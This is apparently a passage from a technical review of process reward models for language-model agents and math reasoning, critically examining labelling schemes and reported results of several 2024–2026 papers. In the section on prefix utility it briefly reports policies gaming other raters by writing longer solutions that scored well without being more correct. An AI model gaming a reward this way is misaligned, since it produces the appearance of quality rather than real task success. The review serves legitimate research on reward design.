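Two groups published process reward models named AgentPRM in 2025, and they compute labels differently. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trains his in an actor–critic loop. The policy attempts each task several times, and the label for an action is the average discounted return of the attempts that took that action after the same history. The reward model learns to predict these averages, the policy then trains to choose actions that the reward model scores highly, and the cycle repeats with new attempts.

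Choudhury calls the targets Monte Carlo estimates, but every attempt starts at the beginning of the task. Two attempts contribute to the same average only if they agree on every action and observation up to that point. This can easily happen in the first few steps, but most later histories will be unique, so the label is just the outcome of a single attempt, with discounting applied. When Choudhury tried training the rater on pairs of actions from the same history, he had to discard every history that occurred only once.

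The test was ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, each limited to 30 actions. Both the policy and the rater were Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters. On 134 games unlike those in training, the policy's success rate was 64.9% after imitating example attempts, and rose to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three cycles. Letting the rater pick the best of 16 proposed actions at every turn raised the last figure to 91.0%. With the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 65.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.1%.

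Those larger models had no training on the game, so the comparison shows that training helps, but not that training with this rater works especially well. The policy's improvement is better evidence, although the last cycle added only about three games. There is no comparison with a policy trained on outcomes alone.

Label noise affected training. In one run with 10,000 attempts, the policy's success rate dropped to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then replaced half of each target with the action's advantage under a reference policy, whose value he had estimated from 70,000 attempts. Training became much steadier, and the success rate reached 82%, compared with 65% for the reference policy.

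His variant *InversePRM* uses no outcomes. It uses an expert's attempts to train the rater to tell the expert's steps (label 1) from the agent's (label 0). The classifier's input is the difference Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next situation and a′ is what the current policy would do there. If Q is the total reward still to come, this difference is the reward for the step alone. The agent's sensible steps also get a 0, but similar steps by the expert get a 1, so the labels don't consistently train the classifier to score such steps low.

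With 10,000 expert attempts, the policy reached 82.8% after one cycle and 86.6% after two. A policy that only imitated the same attempts reached 63.4%. Choudhury attributes the gap to recovery from mistakes, which pure imitation doesn't teach. The expert was an 8-billion-parameter model with a success rate of 91.0%, trained on GPT-4o feedback that was based on privileged information. The approach therefore relies on already having a strong agent. Choudhury also claims that it needs fewer attempts than his outcome-based system, but he reports the number of attempts for that system as 10,000 per cycle in one place and 70,000 in another.

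The other *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trains a rater to capture both "promise" and "progress". Promise is Q, the chance of success after an action. Progress is the advantage, computed as the change in Q from one action to the next. The loss adds the squared error in Q to the squared error in these changes, with equal weight. The labels come from generalized advantage estimation (GAE) with λ = 0.95, using 16 attempts per task and no continuations.

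The tests used WebShop (a simulated shopping site, at most 6 rounds), BabyAI (grid-world navigation, at most 20) and TextCraft (crafting items from Minecraft recipes, also at most 20). The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a beam search that kept eight partial attempts and tried eight actions from each. The figures are percentage success rates, except for BabyAI, which has its own score.

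| Labels behind the rater | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome for whole attempts only | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Outcome copied to every step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Continuations, 16 per step | 70.5 | 88.3 | – |
| GAE, with the progress term | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gains over copied outcomes are substantial on WebShop and TextCraft, but there is almost no difference on BabyAI. Each environment had about 100 test tasks. A model with 0.5 billion parameters gained less, 5 points on WebShop and 6 on TextCraft. The claim that AgentPRM is more than eight times as compute-efficient as its rivals refers to the number of attempts sampled at test time. The saving on labels was smaller, since continuation labels took 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI.

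The comparison with continuations also favors GAE more than it appears to. Xi and colleagues gave the continuation method hard labels, which are extremely lenient with 16 continuations. They also gave it only one starting attempt per task, while GAE had 16. Soft labels from more varied prefixes might have closed the gap.

It isn't obvious why the paper's own labels work so well. With γ = 1, its formulas set the label for progress between neighbouring steps to (1 − λ) times the gap between the later step's label and the rater's score for the earlier step. With λ = 0.95, the progress label can't exceed 0.05. In the failed booking, the labels for the three actions would be 0.04, 0.005 and 0, so choosing the $240 fare would count as a change of about −0.035, when the true change was −0.6. The progress term therefore mostly penalises large jumps between neighbouring scores. Removing it made results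 worse under every sampling strategy tested, so it helps, but possibly by smoothing the scores rather than by assigning credit.

Their other evidence doesn't settle this. They show that actions in successful attempts score higher than actions in failed ones, but a plain forecast would produce the same pattern. They also found that reinforcement learning was more stable with the rater than with the other raters, but they used only its score for the final step as the reward.

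### How much a prefix helps other models

A high value may mean only that the task was easy. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, propose a different target for mathematics, the increase in a solver's success rate when it receives a prefix:

g_s(x, p) = q_s(x, p) − q_s(x, ∅)

Here q_s(x, p) is the rate at which solver s completes problem x correctly from prefix p, and q_s(x, ∅) is its rate from scratch. If a solver succeeds 40% of the time from scratch and 65% of the time with the prefix, the gain is 0.25. If it solves a problem 95% of the time from scratch, almost any sensible prefix has a high value, but none can have a gain above 0.05.

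Zhou and colleagues estimate each prefix's gain by giving it to six small models, which average about 2 billion parameters, and sampling eight continuations from each. They put every model's gains on a common scale and average them. They then pair prefixes from the same problem and drop pairs where the six models disagree about which prefix is better. Pairs with no clear difference are labeled ties, with a target of 0.5. They train their Prefix Utility Model on the remaining pairs to predict which prefix is more useful. The final dataset has 280,000 pairs from 20,000 solutions. Prefixes stop before the final answer so that the Prefix Utility Model can't simply check it, and when paired prefixes come from different solutions, their lengths are nearly equal.

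Pairing prefixes from the same problem has a consequence that the argument for gain overlooks. Both gains subtract the same success rate from scratch, so the subtraction cancels:

g_s(x, p₁) − g_s(x, p₂) = q_s(x, p₁) − q_s(x, p₂)

The baseline slightly changes how much each of the six models counts but otherwise has no effect on the labels. The rater learns which prefix has the higher value, averaged over several solvers, but not how a prefix on an easy problem compares with one on a hard problem.

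The new rater still performed well in beam search on 500 MATH problems with a budget of 100 samples. Qwen2.5 3B solved 78.0% of the problems with it and 66.0% with a rater trained to predict values on the same pool of prefixes. Llama 3.1 8B solved 73.6% and 53.0%, respectively. The subtraction can't explain the difference, so the likelier causes are the mix of solvers, the ranking loss and the removal of pairs on which the solvers disagreed.

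In reinforcement learning, Zhou and colleagues reward each new segment by how much it raises the rater's score. Adding this reward to GRPO increased average accuracy from 55.2% to 58.1%, and using it without an outcome reward gave 57.2%. When two other raters were used alone, accuracy ended at 48% to 49%, as the policy learned to write longer solutions that scored well but weren't correct more often.

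The paper introducing the new method estimates that Math-Shepherd's labels took 18.5 times as much computation. The new method samples more continuations per solution, 336 compared with about 80 for Math-Shepherd, but uses less computation overall because it labels far fewer solutions and uses smaller models.

### What agent environments do to the labels

Continuation labels, including those for gain, require going back to an earlier state, which a real booking site doesn't allow after payment. One can instead start again and repeat the recorded actions, but this lengthens every continuation and fails if the site responds differently the second time. Copied outcomes, Choudhury's averages and GAE can all use ordinary attempts that ran once from start to finish, though each attempt may still require buying a real ticket. Oh and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about these methods when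 they conclude that the agents that most need step-level evaluation are the hardest to build a rater for.

A method that avoids resets in training can still depend on them later. Xi and colleagues' beam search continues several branches of the same attempt at once, so it needs an environment it can copy. Choudhury considers beam search impractical for agents because their actions have uncertain effects, so possible future states can't be listed in advance. His rater compares proposed actions before the agent carries out any of them. This also gave him an easy substitute for resets in training. He had the policy practise on histories, half of them from the expert's attempts, and success after one cycle rose from 73.9% to 82%. The policy proposed actions for the recorded text and the rater scored them, so the game never had to return to those points.

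Randomness in the environment adds variance but no bias to labels copied from final outcomes, because lucky and unlucky attempts from the same prefix both count towards the average. Continuations also average over luck, provided each one draws its own random numbers. If a simulator restores its random-number generator with the rest of its state, all eight continuations may encounter the same sold-out fare, and the true error is then larger than 0.15.

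Xi and colleagues' definition of progress assumes that an action always leads to the same result, which creates a more specific problem. In the previous section's example, trying to pay had a value of 0.84 before the website responded, and the chance of passing fell to 0.3 when the session expired. If the agent always starts a new search in that situation, the search has an advantage of zero. Its progress, however, is 0.3 − 0.84 = −0.54, because it includes the drop caused by the expired session. This problem is largely absent from the three test environments but would occur on live websites.

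All of these labels go out of date as the policy changes. If the flight agent learns to read the conditions before it pays, choosing the $240 fare becomes nearly harmless, but a rater trained on the old labels will still score it 0.1. Choudhury reduces this mismatch by keeping each new policy close to the previous one and retraining the rater every cycle. The success rate levelled off within a cycle, which he attributes to the policy moving beyond the rater's training data, and rose again after retraining.

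Using several solvers, as Zhou and colleagues do, makes labels less dependent on any one policy. Their rater still improved the selection of solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model, much larger than any that had supplied its labels. But the rater worked better for a weaker policy when they gave the weaker solvers more weight, and better for a stronger policy when they gave the stronger solvers more weight, so the labels still depend partly on which solvers continue the trajectories. Reinforcement learning produces fresh attempts anyway, so renewing copied outcomes and GAE labels takes little extra computation, whereas continuation labels require repeating all the extra runs each time the policy changes.

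## Can step scores be extracted from a model trained only on whole trajectories?

An implicit process reward model learns only from whole attempts, unlike most of the raters in the previous section, which learned from a target at every prefix. Its step scores come from how language models compute probabilities. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) developed the method for mathematics in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*.

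### How a total splits into steps

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it, and the product of these is the probability of a whole solution y. Yuan and colleagues start with two identical copies of a model. One of them, the reference model π_ref, never changes. They train the other, π, until the score

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

is high for correct solutions and low for incorrect ones, where β is a constant that sets the scale. They tried several training losses. One converts r(y) into a probability with the logistic function σ and compares it with the pass/fail label. Another, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), takes a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and widens the gap between their scores.

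The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the total splits exactly into one part per step:

r(y) = Σ_t β log [π(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)]

Here y_t is step t and y_<t is everything before it. A step that is twice as probable under π as under π_ref scores β log 2. Each step's score depends only on the text up to the end of that step, so this method can score a partial trajectory without the rest of it.

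Yuan and colleagues claim that the running total q_t, the sum of the first t parts, is a value. Each part would then be a change in value. Their proof averages the probability ratio over all the ways in which the reference model might continue a prefix h. With c for a continuation,

E[π(h, c) / π_ref(h, c)] = [π(h) / π_ref(h)] × Σ_c π(c | h) = π(h) / π_ref(h)

because the probabilities of all continuations add up to 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

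q_t = β log E[exp(r(y)/β) | h]

So the running total is a kind of average of the final score over the reference model's continuations. The proof doesn't use the correctness labels, though, and holds for any two language models, trained or not. For q_t to track the chance of success, r(y) has to reflect correctness on everything the reference model might generate from h, not only on the training solutions.

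The running total q_t also differs from the ordinary average because the exponential gives extra weight to high scores. It approaches the mean as β becomes large and the maximum as β approaches zero. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, then with β = 0.05, which Yuan and colleagues use, a prefix that leads to a pass 70% of the time has a running total of 0.98, and one that leads to a pass 10% of the time has 0.88. In the flight example, the fare that ruined the booking would barely lower the score. For forecasting an agent's success, the ordinary mean is the right target. Yuan and colleagues see an advantage in a number between the mean and the maximum because they expect mean labels to be too low and maximum labels too high, but a number in between isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

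The running total is also zero before the first step, so the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's solutions must be 1 for every problem, easy or hard. In the example above, this shifts all the scores by the same amount. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, its correct solutions can't all score above β log 2, which is 0.035 and corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.51. A few training solutions can score much higher, because each makes up a tiny share of the reference model's output. The score can therefore rank solutions to one problem, but it can't accurately predict whether each of them is correct.

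### The same total with different credit

Suppose a successful flight booking has three steps (search, choose the refundable fare, pay) and a total score of 2. Step scores of (1, 1, 0) and (3, −2, 1) both add up to 2. The first set gives the search and the choice of fare equal credit, while the second gives the search too much and penalizes the choice that made the booking succeed. A loss that depends only on the total is the same for both, so this attempt's label does not favor the first set over the second.

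Training on other attempts can narrow down how credit is divided among steps. If training fixed the score of every possible attempt, those scores and the reference model would determine the probabilities under π, which would determine every step score. In practice, the training data cover only a tiny fraction of possible attempts, so the division of credit depends on how the model generalizes.

The evidence from Yuan and colleagues is mostly about choosing between complete solutions. They trained on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then used the lowest step score in a solution to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems. The DPO version picked a correct solution 50.4% of the time, averaged over these settings and the three models that wrote the solutions. The version trained directly on pass/fail labels did so 48.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for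 their implementation of Math-Shepherd, which used 38.8 times as much computation. This is a good result for a method that uses so little computation. However, the untrained reference model's own probabilities reached 45.8%, so training added only 4.6 percentage points for the DPO version and 2.6 for the pass/fail version.

One of their side experiments casts some doubt on interpreting the parts as credit. If training had moved probability towards steps that lead to correct answers, π should have become better at solving problems. But the DPO version, their best rater, solved only 25.8% of the MATH problems, down from 45.2% before training. The only version that got better at solving problems, reaching 46.6%, was the worst rater.

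### Training the running score directly

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that the method trains one quantity and uses another. Training constrains the total, while a search procedure or reinforcement learning uses the parts, which may reflect formatting that happens to be common in successful solutions. Their Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) keeps the log-ratio but supervises it at every prefix. For a prefix of t tokens, the score is the average per token:

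v_t = (β/t) Σ_{i≤t} log [π(y_i | y_<i) / π_ref(y_i | y_<i)]

The target for every prefix is the attempt's final outcome, so this is the copied-outcome method of the previous section with a different kind of rater. The loss also includes a margin that pushes scores above 5 in successful attempts and below −5 in failed ones. Gao and colleagues accept that, because of this margin, σ(v_t) separates good prefixes from bad ones but is not a calibrated probability.

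The new loss does distinguish the two sets of step scores in the example, but it is lower for the strange one. If each step is a single token, the running averages are (1, 1, 0.67) and (3, 0.5, 0.67). Ignoring the margin, the mean loss is 0.35 for the first set and 0.31 for the second. The second set has the lower loss on this attempt alone because it predicts success earlier. Correcting this requires failed attempts with similar openings.

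ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematics solutions, tests whether a rater can find the first wrong step or recognize that there isn't one. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. The table compares IPVRM with an implicit process reward model trained on the same data. The table also gives the average accuracy of policies on five mathematics benchmarks after GRPO, either with only the final outcome as reward or with IPVRM's step scores added.

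| Model | F1, implicit model | F1, IPVRM | Policy, outcome only | Policy, with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

IPVRM was better at finding errors on all four models, though by only 3.4 points on the largest. When the raters were used to choose between complete solutions, the largest model's average was almost the same with either one, at 46.8% and 46.7%. This fits the diagnosis, because a total score can be good enough for ranking finished solutions even if its parts are unreliable.

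The gains in reinforcement learning are smaller and come from single training runs. Gao and colleagues raised the policy results a little further, to 37.7% for Qwen3 8B, by also updating the policy on likely tokens that it hadn't chosen. Scoring these tokens requires no new attempts, because a language model already computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary. In one experiment, retraining the rater on the policy's latest attempts made its accuracy fall sharply towards chance. Rebalancing the data for easy and hard problems prevented this.

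IPVRM doesn't fully remove the mismatch. Its loss supervises the average per token, but the step scores for reinforcement learning are changes in the sum. If the average stays at 5 while the solution grows, the sum rises by 5 with each token, and text that leaves the forecast unchanged earns a positive score. (Subtracting the group's mean before the policy update removes some of this.)

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict correct answers. They took 2,500 candidate tokens at random points in solutions, generated one continuation from each, and recorded whether the answer was correct. The running score after the token predicted the result moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.64. AUROC is the probability that a random success outscores a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The change in score due to the token barely correlated with the result (0.02). They reasonably point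 out that one token rarely decides whether a solution succeeds. The test can't rule out a small effect, but it doesn't support treating the change as a measure of the token's contribution.

### Step rewards learned alongside an agent

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapt the method to agents in a system called iStar. An agent's trajectory contains text from the environment as well as its own, so they count only the tokens in the agent's actions (which include its written reasoning). The reward for action a_t after history h_t is

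r_t = β log [π(a_t | h_t) / π_old(a_t | h_t)]

where π is the reward model and π_old is the most recent version of the policy. Each round of training works as follows.

1. The policy attempts the same task several times, and a verifier or another model scores the results.
2. The reward model trains on pairs of a better and a worse trajectory, using a DPO loss on the sum of the action rewards in each.
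3. The step rewards, normalized over all the steps in the group, give each action its own advantage.
4. The policy trains on the sum of this advantage and the usual advantage for the whole trajectory.

Training the two models together keeps the reward model up to date. Liu and colleagues describe their objective as guaranteed to yield a step-wise reward function. This is true in a narrow sense, because the total is a sum of step rewards. But the loss depends only on the difference between two totals, so it is still the same for step rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (3, −2, 1), which both sum to 2.

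The results for agents are nevertheless encouraging. On the simulated shopping site WebShop, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. Its success rate was 77.4% with outcome rewards alone and 86.5% with iStar. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, reached 84.1%, but its results overlap with iStar's given the variation over three runs. iStar's advantage is clearer on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. iStar reached 91.7%, compared with 86.3% for RLOO alone and 85.9% for GiGPO. All figures are the best scores during validation.

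SOTOPIA is a set of social conversations in which each participant has a private goal and GPT-4o rates the result from 0 to 10. No verifier can check these outcomes, but iStar needs only a preference between trajectories. On the hard scenarios, iStar raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the model talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues incorrectly report these gains as 14% and 48%; they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

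Comparing variants of iStar gives some evidence that dividing trajectories into steps matters. In a single WebShop run, RLOO alone reached 76.6% and the full iStar system reached 89.1%. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%, and rewarding individual tokens gave 82.0%. On VisualSokoban, even the game's own step rewards helped less than iStar's. These results make it unlikely that the extra rewards work only as a bonus for good trajectories. They don't show whether iStar rewards the right steps, because a policy can improve even when its rewards are correct only on average.

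### Scores from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning

Oh and colleagues score steps without a reward model. Developers usually train a language model with reinforcement learning before release, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. For each action, Oh and colleagues take the log-ratio of the probabilities assigned by the released model and the reference model, which they call the *progress advantage*. Their derivation also covers environments that respond at random, where the earlier argument fails.

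Let Q(s, a) be the expected reward after an action, as before, but less any later penalties. The best policy in each situation maximizes

Σ_a π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − β log (π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))]

The solution is to multiply each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential factor:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β]

V(s) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It is also the best achievable value in that situation, with the penalty included. Rearranging gives

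β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which is the action's advantage. In the flight example, the refundable fare leads to a pass 90% of the time and the $240 fare 10% of the time, and the reference model picks them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. With β = 0.4, the best policy picks them with probabilities 0.957 and 0.043. The log-ratios then give the refundable fare +0.10 and the $240 fare −0.70, a difference of 0.8, exactly as in the chances of passing.

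The random responses cause no trouble here because Q is already an average over them. They do matter when someone adds up the scores. In a random environment, the total reward of an attempt is

Σ_t r_t = V(s_0) + Σ_t β log [π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)] + luck

where luck is the sum of the differences between the value after each response and its expected value. If the airline's session expires during payment, the attempt can fail although every action had a good score. In mathematics there are no such responses, the last term is zero, and the action scores differ from the total reward only by a constant. A method such as iStar, which trains the sum of action scores to follow the outcome, makes the actions account for the luck as well. Over enough attempts some of this should average out.

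The derivation makes its own demanding assumption, that the released model is optimal for the reward used in its post-training. The advantage is defined with respect to that reward, which may have little to do with a task such as booking flights. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can barely check whether a public model is close to optimal. Outsiders also rarely have the true reference model and usually substitute the base model from before post-training.

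### What the progress advantage predicts

Oh and colleagues generated eight trajectories per task on four agent benchmarks and picked the one with the highest score. For Gemma4 4B, the average success rate was 38.8%, compared with 33.1% for a random pick and 33.6% for the best of three trained reward models. For Qwen3.5 9B, the corresponding figures were 62.1%, 54.7% and 54.9%. The gains varied by benchmark. On WebShop, Qwen3.5's success rate rose from 26.4% to 42.0%, and always picking the best trajectory would have given 49.0%. Compared with a single attempt in which the model always took its most likely token, the method did equally well on the tool-calling benchmark BFCL and worse on AgentDojo.

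They also used the progress advantage to predict whether an attempt had succeeded on τ²-bench, where agents deal with customers. On 50 airline tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 over four models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, scored between 0.52 and 0.73 on the same attempts. On 114 retail tasks, Claude mostly did better, scoring above 0.85 for three of the four models, while the progress advantage stayed between 0.66 and 0.72. It isn't clear why the two domains differ so much. The progress advantage could also judge another model's work. For example, Gemma4 4B predicted the success of Qwen3.5's airline attempts with an AUROC of 0.75.

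Results depend a good deal on how the token scores are combined. Averaging them within each step and taking the lowest step score worked well for choosing trajectories, while averaging the highest token score from each step worked best for predicting success. Oh and colleagues chose the combination separately for each task, which favors their method, but they report that a single fixed combination still beat the alternatives.

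The most direct test of the individual step scores used Who & When, a set of failed attempts by groups of agents in which one step is marked as the decisive error. Oh and colleagues picked the lowest-scoring step as the error. On the part of the benchmark with hand-built agent systems, this performed nearly as well as AgenTracer, a model trained specifically for the task. But the result is modest, because the task is hard for every method they tried, including AgenTracer.

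In a controlled experiment on how much the reference matters, Oh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two puzzle games, so that the true reference was known, and then chose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. In Sokoban, where moves always have the same effect, using the true reference led to a successful choice every time. Substituting the base model beat a random pick by only 4.1 points, and a blend of the base and final models recovered about 60% of the difference. In FrozenLake, where an intended move works only 80% of the time, all three references gave similar improvements and fell far short of a perfect choice. This is to be expected, because the score measures actions and leaves out luck, which makes it suitable for assigning credit but worse at predicting which attempts succeed.

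### Step labels from a judge of outcomes

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, also train with outcome labels alone, but their model writes out its step labels. Their method, TIPS, gives a language model a problem with a complete solution. The model writes its reasoning, a verdict on each step, and then a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the final verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to everything the model wrote, including the step labels. The reward doesn't directly check whether those labels are right. If careful step checking leads to better final verdicts, training should reinforce it. TIPS reads the whole solution before labeling the first step, so it isn't a prefix-only rater.

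Fan and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the written reasoning Z must reveal about the true step labels Y:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

D is the true outcome, and R is the model's internal representation before it starts to reason. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome at that point, in bits. The second depends on the error rate P_e of the final verdict. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain after learning every step label. If the outcome is initially a coin flip (1 bit), the verdict is wrong 5% of the time (0.29 bits), and the step labels leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the reasoning must contain at least 0.61 bits about the steps. If the labels leave 0.6 bits instead, as they might for an agent that can recover from mistakes, the bound falls to 0.11 bits.

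However, the bound doesn't guarantee that the model finds the right step. A pass/fail outcome contains at most one bit, so the bound can't exceed one bit, but locating an error among ten equally likely steps takes about 3.3 bits. Reasoning could satisfy the bound by establishing only that the solution was wrong somewhere.

The case for TIPS rests on its results, which are strong in mathematics. Training on 3,200 labeled solutions raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3 4B Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2 and that of the Instruct version from 63.8 to 77.7. An implicit process reward model that Fan and colleagues trained from the Instruct version scored 26.7 with the same amount of data and 41.5 with 197,000 solutions. The difference can't be attributed to the training signal alone, because TIPS also receives the full solution and generates written reasoning before it answers, and because the Instruct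 version had most of its final score before training.

Fan and colleagues also tested TIPS on agents, using AgentProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a multi-turn trajectory. Average accuracy rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for the Thinking model and from 42.5% to 45.0% for the Instruct model. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 17.2 points on the general-assistant tasks of GAIA but lost 3.2 on the question-answering tasks of HotPotQA. The bound would suggest these smaller gains if an agent's step labels are less informative about its final success, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation separately.

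## Can a judge that has seen the ending label earlier steps reliably?

A language model that reads a finished flight booking can see things the agent couldn't when it chose a $240 fare, such as a confirmation page showing that the ticket is non-refundable. Developers use such a model as a *hindsight teacher*, which labels each step using knowledge from after the step or from outside the attempt. A prefix-only rater can then learn from those labels. The extra knowledge can make the labels more accurate, but it can also lead the teacher to label a blunder as a good decision because the attempt happened to turn out well.

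### What the teacher reads

| Information | What it shows about choosing the $240 fare | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Next observation | The website accepted the choice and opened the payment page | It mixes the action with the website's response |
| Later steps | The agent never checked the conditions, and the ticket was non-refundable | They include later luck and later mistakes |
| Pass or fail | The booking failed | It doesn't show which step was at fault |
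| Reference answer | The fare isn't on the list of acceptable ones | Other good routes may count as errors |
| Hidden task state | The airline's database lists the refund rules | The agent may have had no way to know them |

For a rater that scores completed steps, the next observation isn't hindsight, because it belongs to the prefix.

Later steps contain both facts that were already true when the agent made its choice, such as the fare's conditions, and events that hadn't happened yet, such as an expired session. The facts help a teacher judge the choice, while the events mostly reflect luck and the agent's later decisions. *HiMPO* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for agents that keep a memory of their work. Training may penalize a sensible memory update because a tool later failed or the agent later reasoned badly.

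If a teacher includes the outcome in an exact calculation of value, the calculation can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Value is the expected reward given what is known. Once the teacher knows that the attempt failed, the expected reward is 0 before the search, after the search and after the choice of fare, so every step has an advantage of zero. The teacher can only treat the failure as a clue that something went wrong and look for where.

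A reference answer and the hidden refund rules don't have this problem, because they exist before the agent starts and can't reflect its luck.

### A critic that knows the reference solution

In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give a reference solution to a critic that rates an agent's turns. In their main task, the agent receives a short description of a Python function and has up to ten exchanges with a simulated collaborator to learn the details. The collaborator is a language model that can see the reference code but explains it only in words. Ten hidden unit tests then determine whether the agent's function passes. In a second task, the agent designs a web page, and its reward is the page's visual similarity to a target page.

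Suppose that the agent asks how the function should treat empty inputs. The final tests reveal only much later, and mixed with everything else, whether this was a useful question. A critic that can read the reference code can see immediately that empty inputs need special treatment. It estimates

A(o, a, c) = Q(o, a, c) − V(o, c)

where o is the conversation so far, a is the agent's message and c is the hidden information. Q and V still refer to a policy that can't see c, so asking for a missing detail can have a high advantage even though the critic already knows the answer. The policy also chooses its message without seeing c, so by Baisero and Amato's argument, these better-informed advantages average out to the ordinary ones.

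Zhou, Jiang and colleagues mention the final outcome as another example of information the critic could be given. However, their formal set-up draws this information, c, at the start of the task and keeps it constant. A reference solution fits that description, but the final outcome does not because it depends on what the agent does during the task.

The critic computes a turn's score from the average log-probability of the turn's tokens, and training compares a better conversation with a worse one. As with iStar, this comparison does not specify how to divide credit among turns, though access to the reference should help the critic divide it sensibly.

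The method improved success and win rates by 6 percentage points over other multi-turn training methods, and Llama 3.1 8B trained with it matched or exceeded GPT-4o. It learned from existing conversations (15,000 for the programming task), which is useful when collecting new ones would take up a person's time. The 6-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of privileged information, because the method also changes the training objective to suit language models better.

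### From a finished attempt to step labels

*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses hindsight labels to improve a critic that estimates, before each action, whether the action will advance the task.

1. The critic gives its estimate before each action, and the system saves it.
2. After the attempt ends, a language model receives the task and the full sequence of steps. On web tasks, it sees each step as an operation, a page element and the agent's stated reason.
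3. The model labels every step 1 (productive) or 0 (unproductive) in a single answer.
4. It does this five times with some randomness in its sampling, and each step gets the majority label.
5. The system stores the label with the task, a summary of the situation, the action, the feedback that followed and the critic's original estimate.
6. When the critic has to judge a new action in a later task, it first reads up to two productive and two unproductive examples with similar wording.

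No model's parameters change, so the critic learns only from the examples in its prompt. Each example pairs the critic's earlier estimate with the label assigned later, which lets it correct for overconfidence. The example bank stays fixed during an attempt, so information from later steps cannot leak into the scores of earlier ones.

On Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, the bank with hindsight labels lowered GPT-5.4's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.318 to 0.176. ECE is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of productive steps across groups of predictions with similar confidence. A bank with labels from the benchmark's own rules lowered ECE to 0.169, so the hindsight labels achieved 95% of the improvement from the benchmark's labels. On AMEX, a set of recorded phone tasks, they achieved 61% of it.

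The 95% is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 19.4% of the steps on Mind2Web were productive by the benchmark's rules, so a critic that gave every step 0.194 would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing between steps. The labels could therefore provide most of the improvement just by getting the overall share roughly right. AUROC, which measures ranking, rose only from 0.672 to 0.704. Both benchmarks also replay recordings, so the later pages don't depend on the agent's choices and can't show the consequences of its actions, which is the main thing hindsight is supposed to add.

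The better ranking still helped somewhat with filtering out incorrect steps. After the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed, 28.8% of the remaining steps were correct, compared with 23.4% when the scores came from a critic that reasoned about each step without examples.

### Weighting segments by a hindsight ratio

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HISR*, use hindsight to estimate a step's importance. GPT-4o divides each attempt into segments that match sub-goals, such as finding a bowl or washing it. A reward model learns to give the segments scores that add up to the final outcome. A separate hindsight model learns to fill in a missing action from everything before and after it, and the action's importance is roughly

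z(a) = π_hind(a | earlier and later steps) / π(a | earlier steps)

where π is the policy. HISR averages the logarithm of this ratio over the action's tokens, and a constant controls how far apart the scores are.

Bayes' rule shows what the ratio measures. If h is the prefix, f is what happened later and all the probabilities are exact, then

P(a | h, f) / P(a | h) = P(f | h, a) / P(f | h)

The ratio is high if the action made the later events more likely, whether those events were good or bad. In the flight example, the agent fails 90% of the time after choosing the $240 fare and 30% of the time overall from that point. If f is only the failure, the choice has a ratio of 3. If f also includes a payment page showing $240, the page reveals the choice, so the hindsight model's probability for it rises from 0.25 to nearly 1, for a ratio of about 4. The refundable fare, which the policy picks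 75% of the time, cannot have a ratio above 1.33. Rare actions that leave visible traces can therefore look important even if they made no difference to the outcome.

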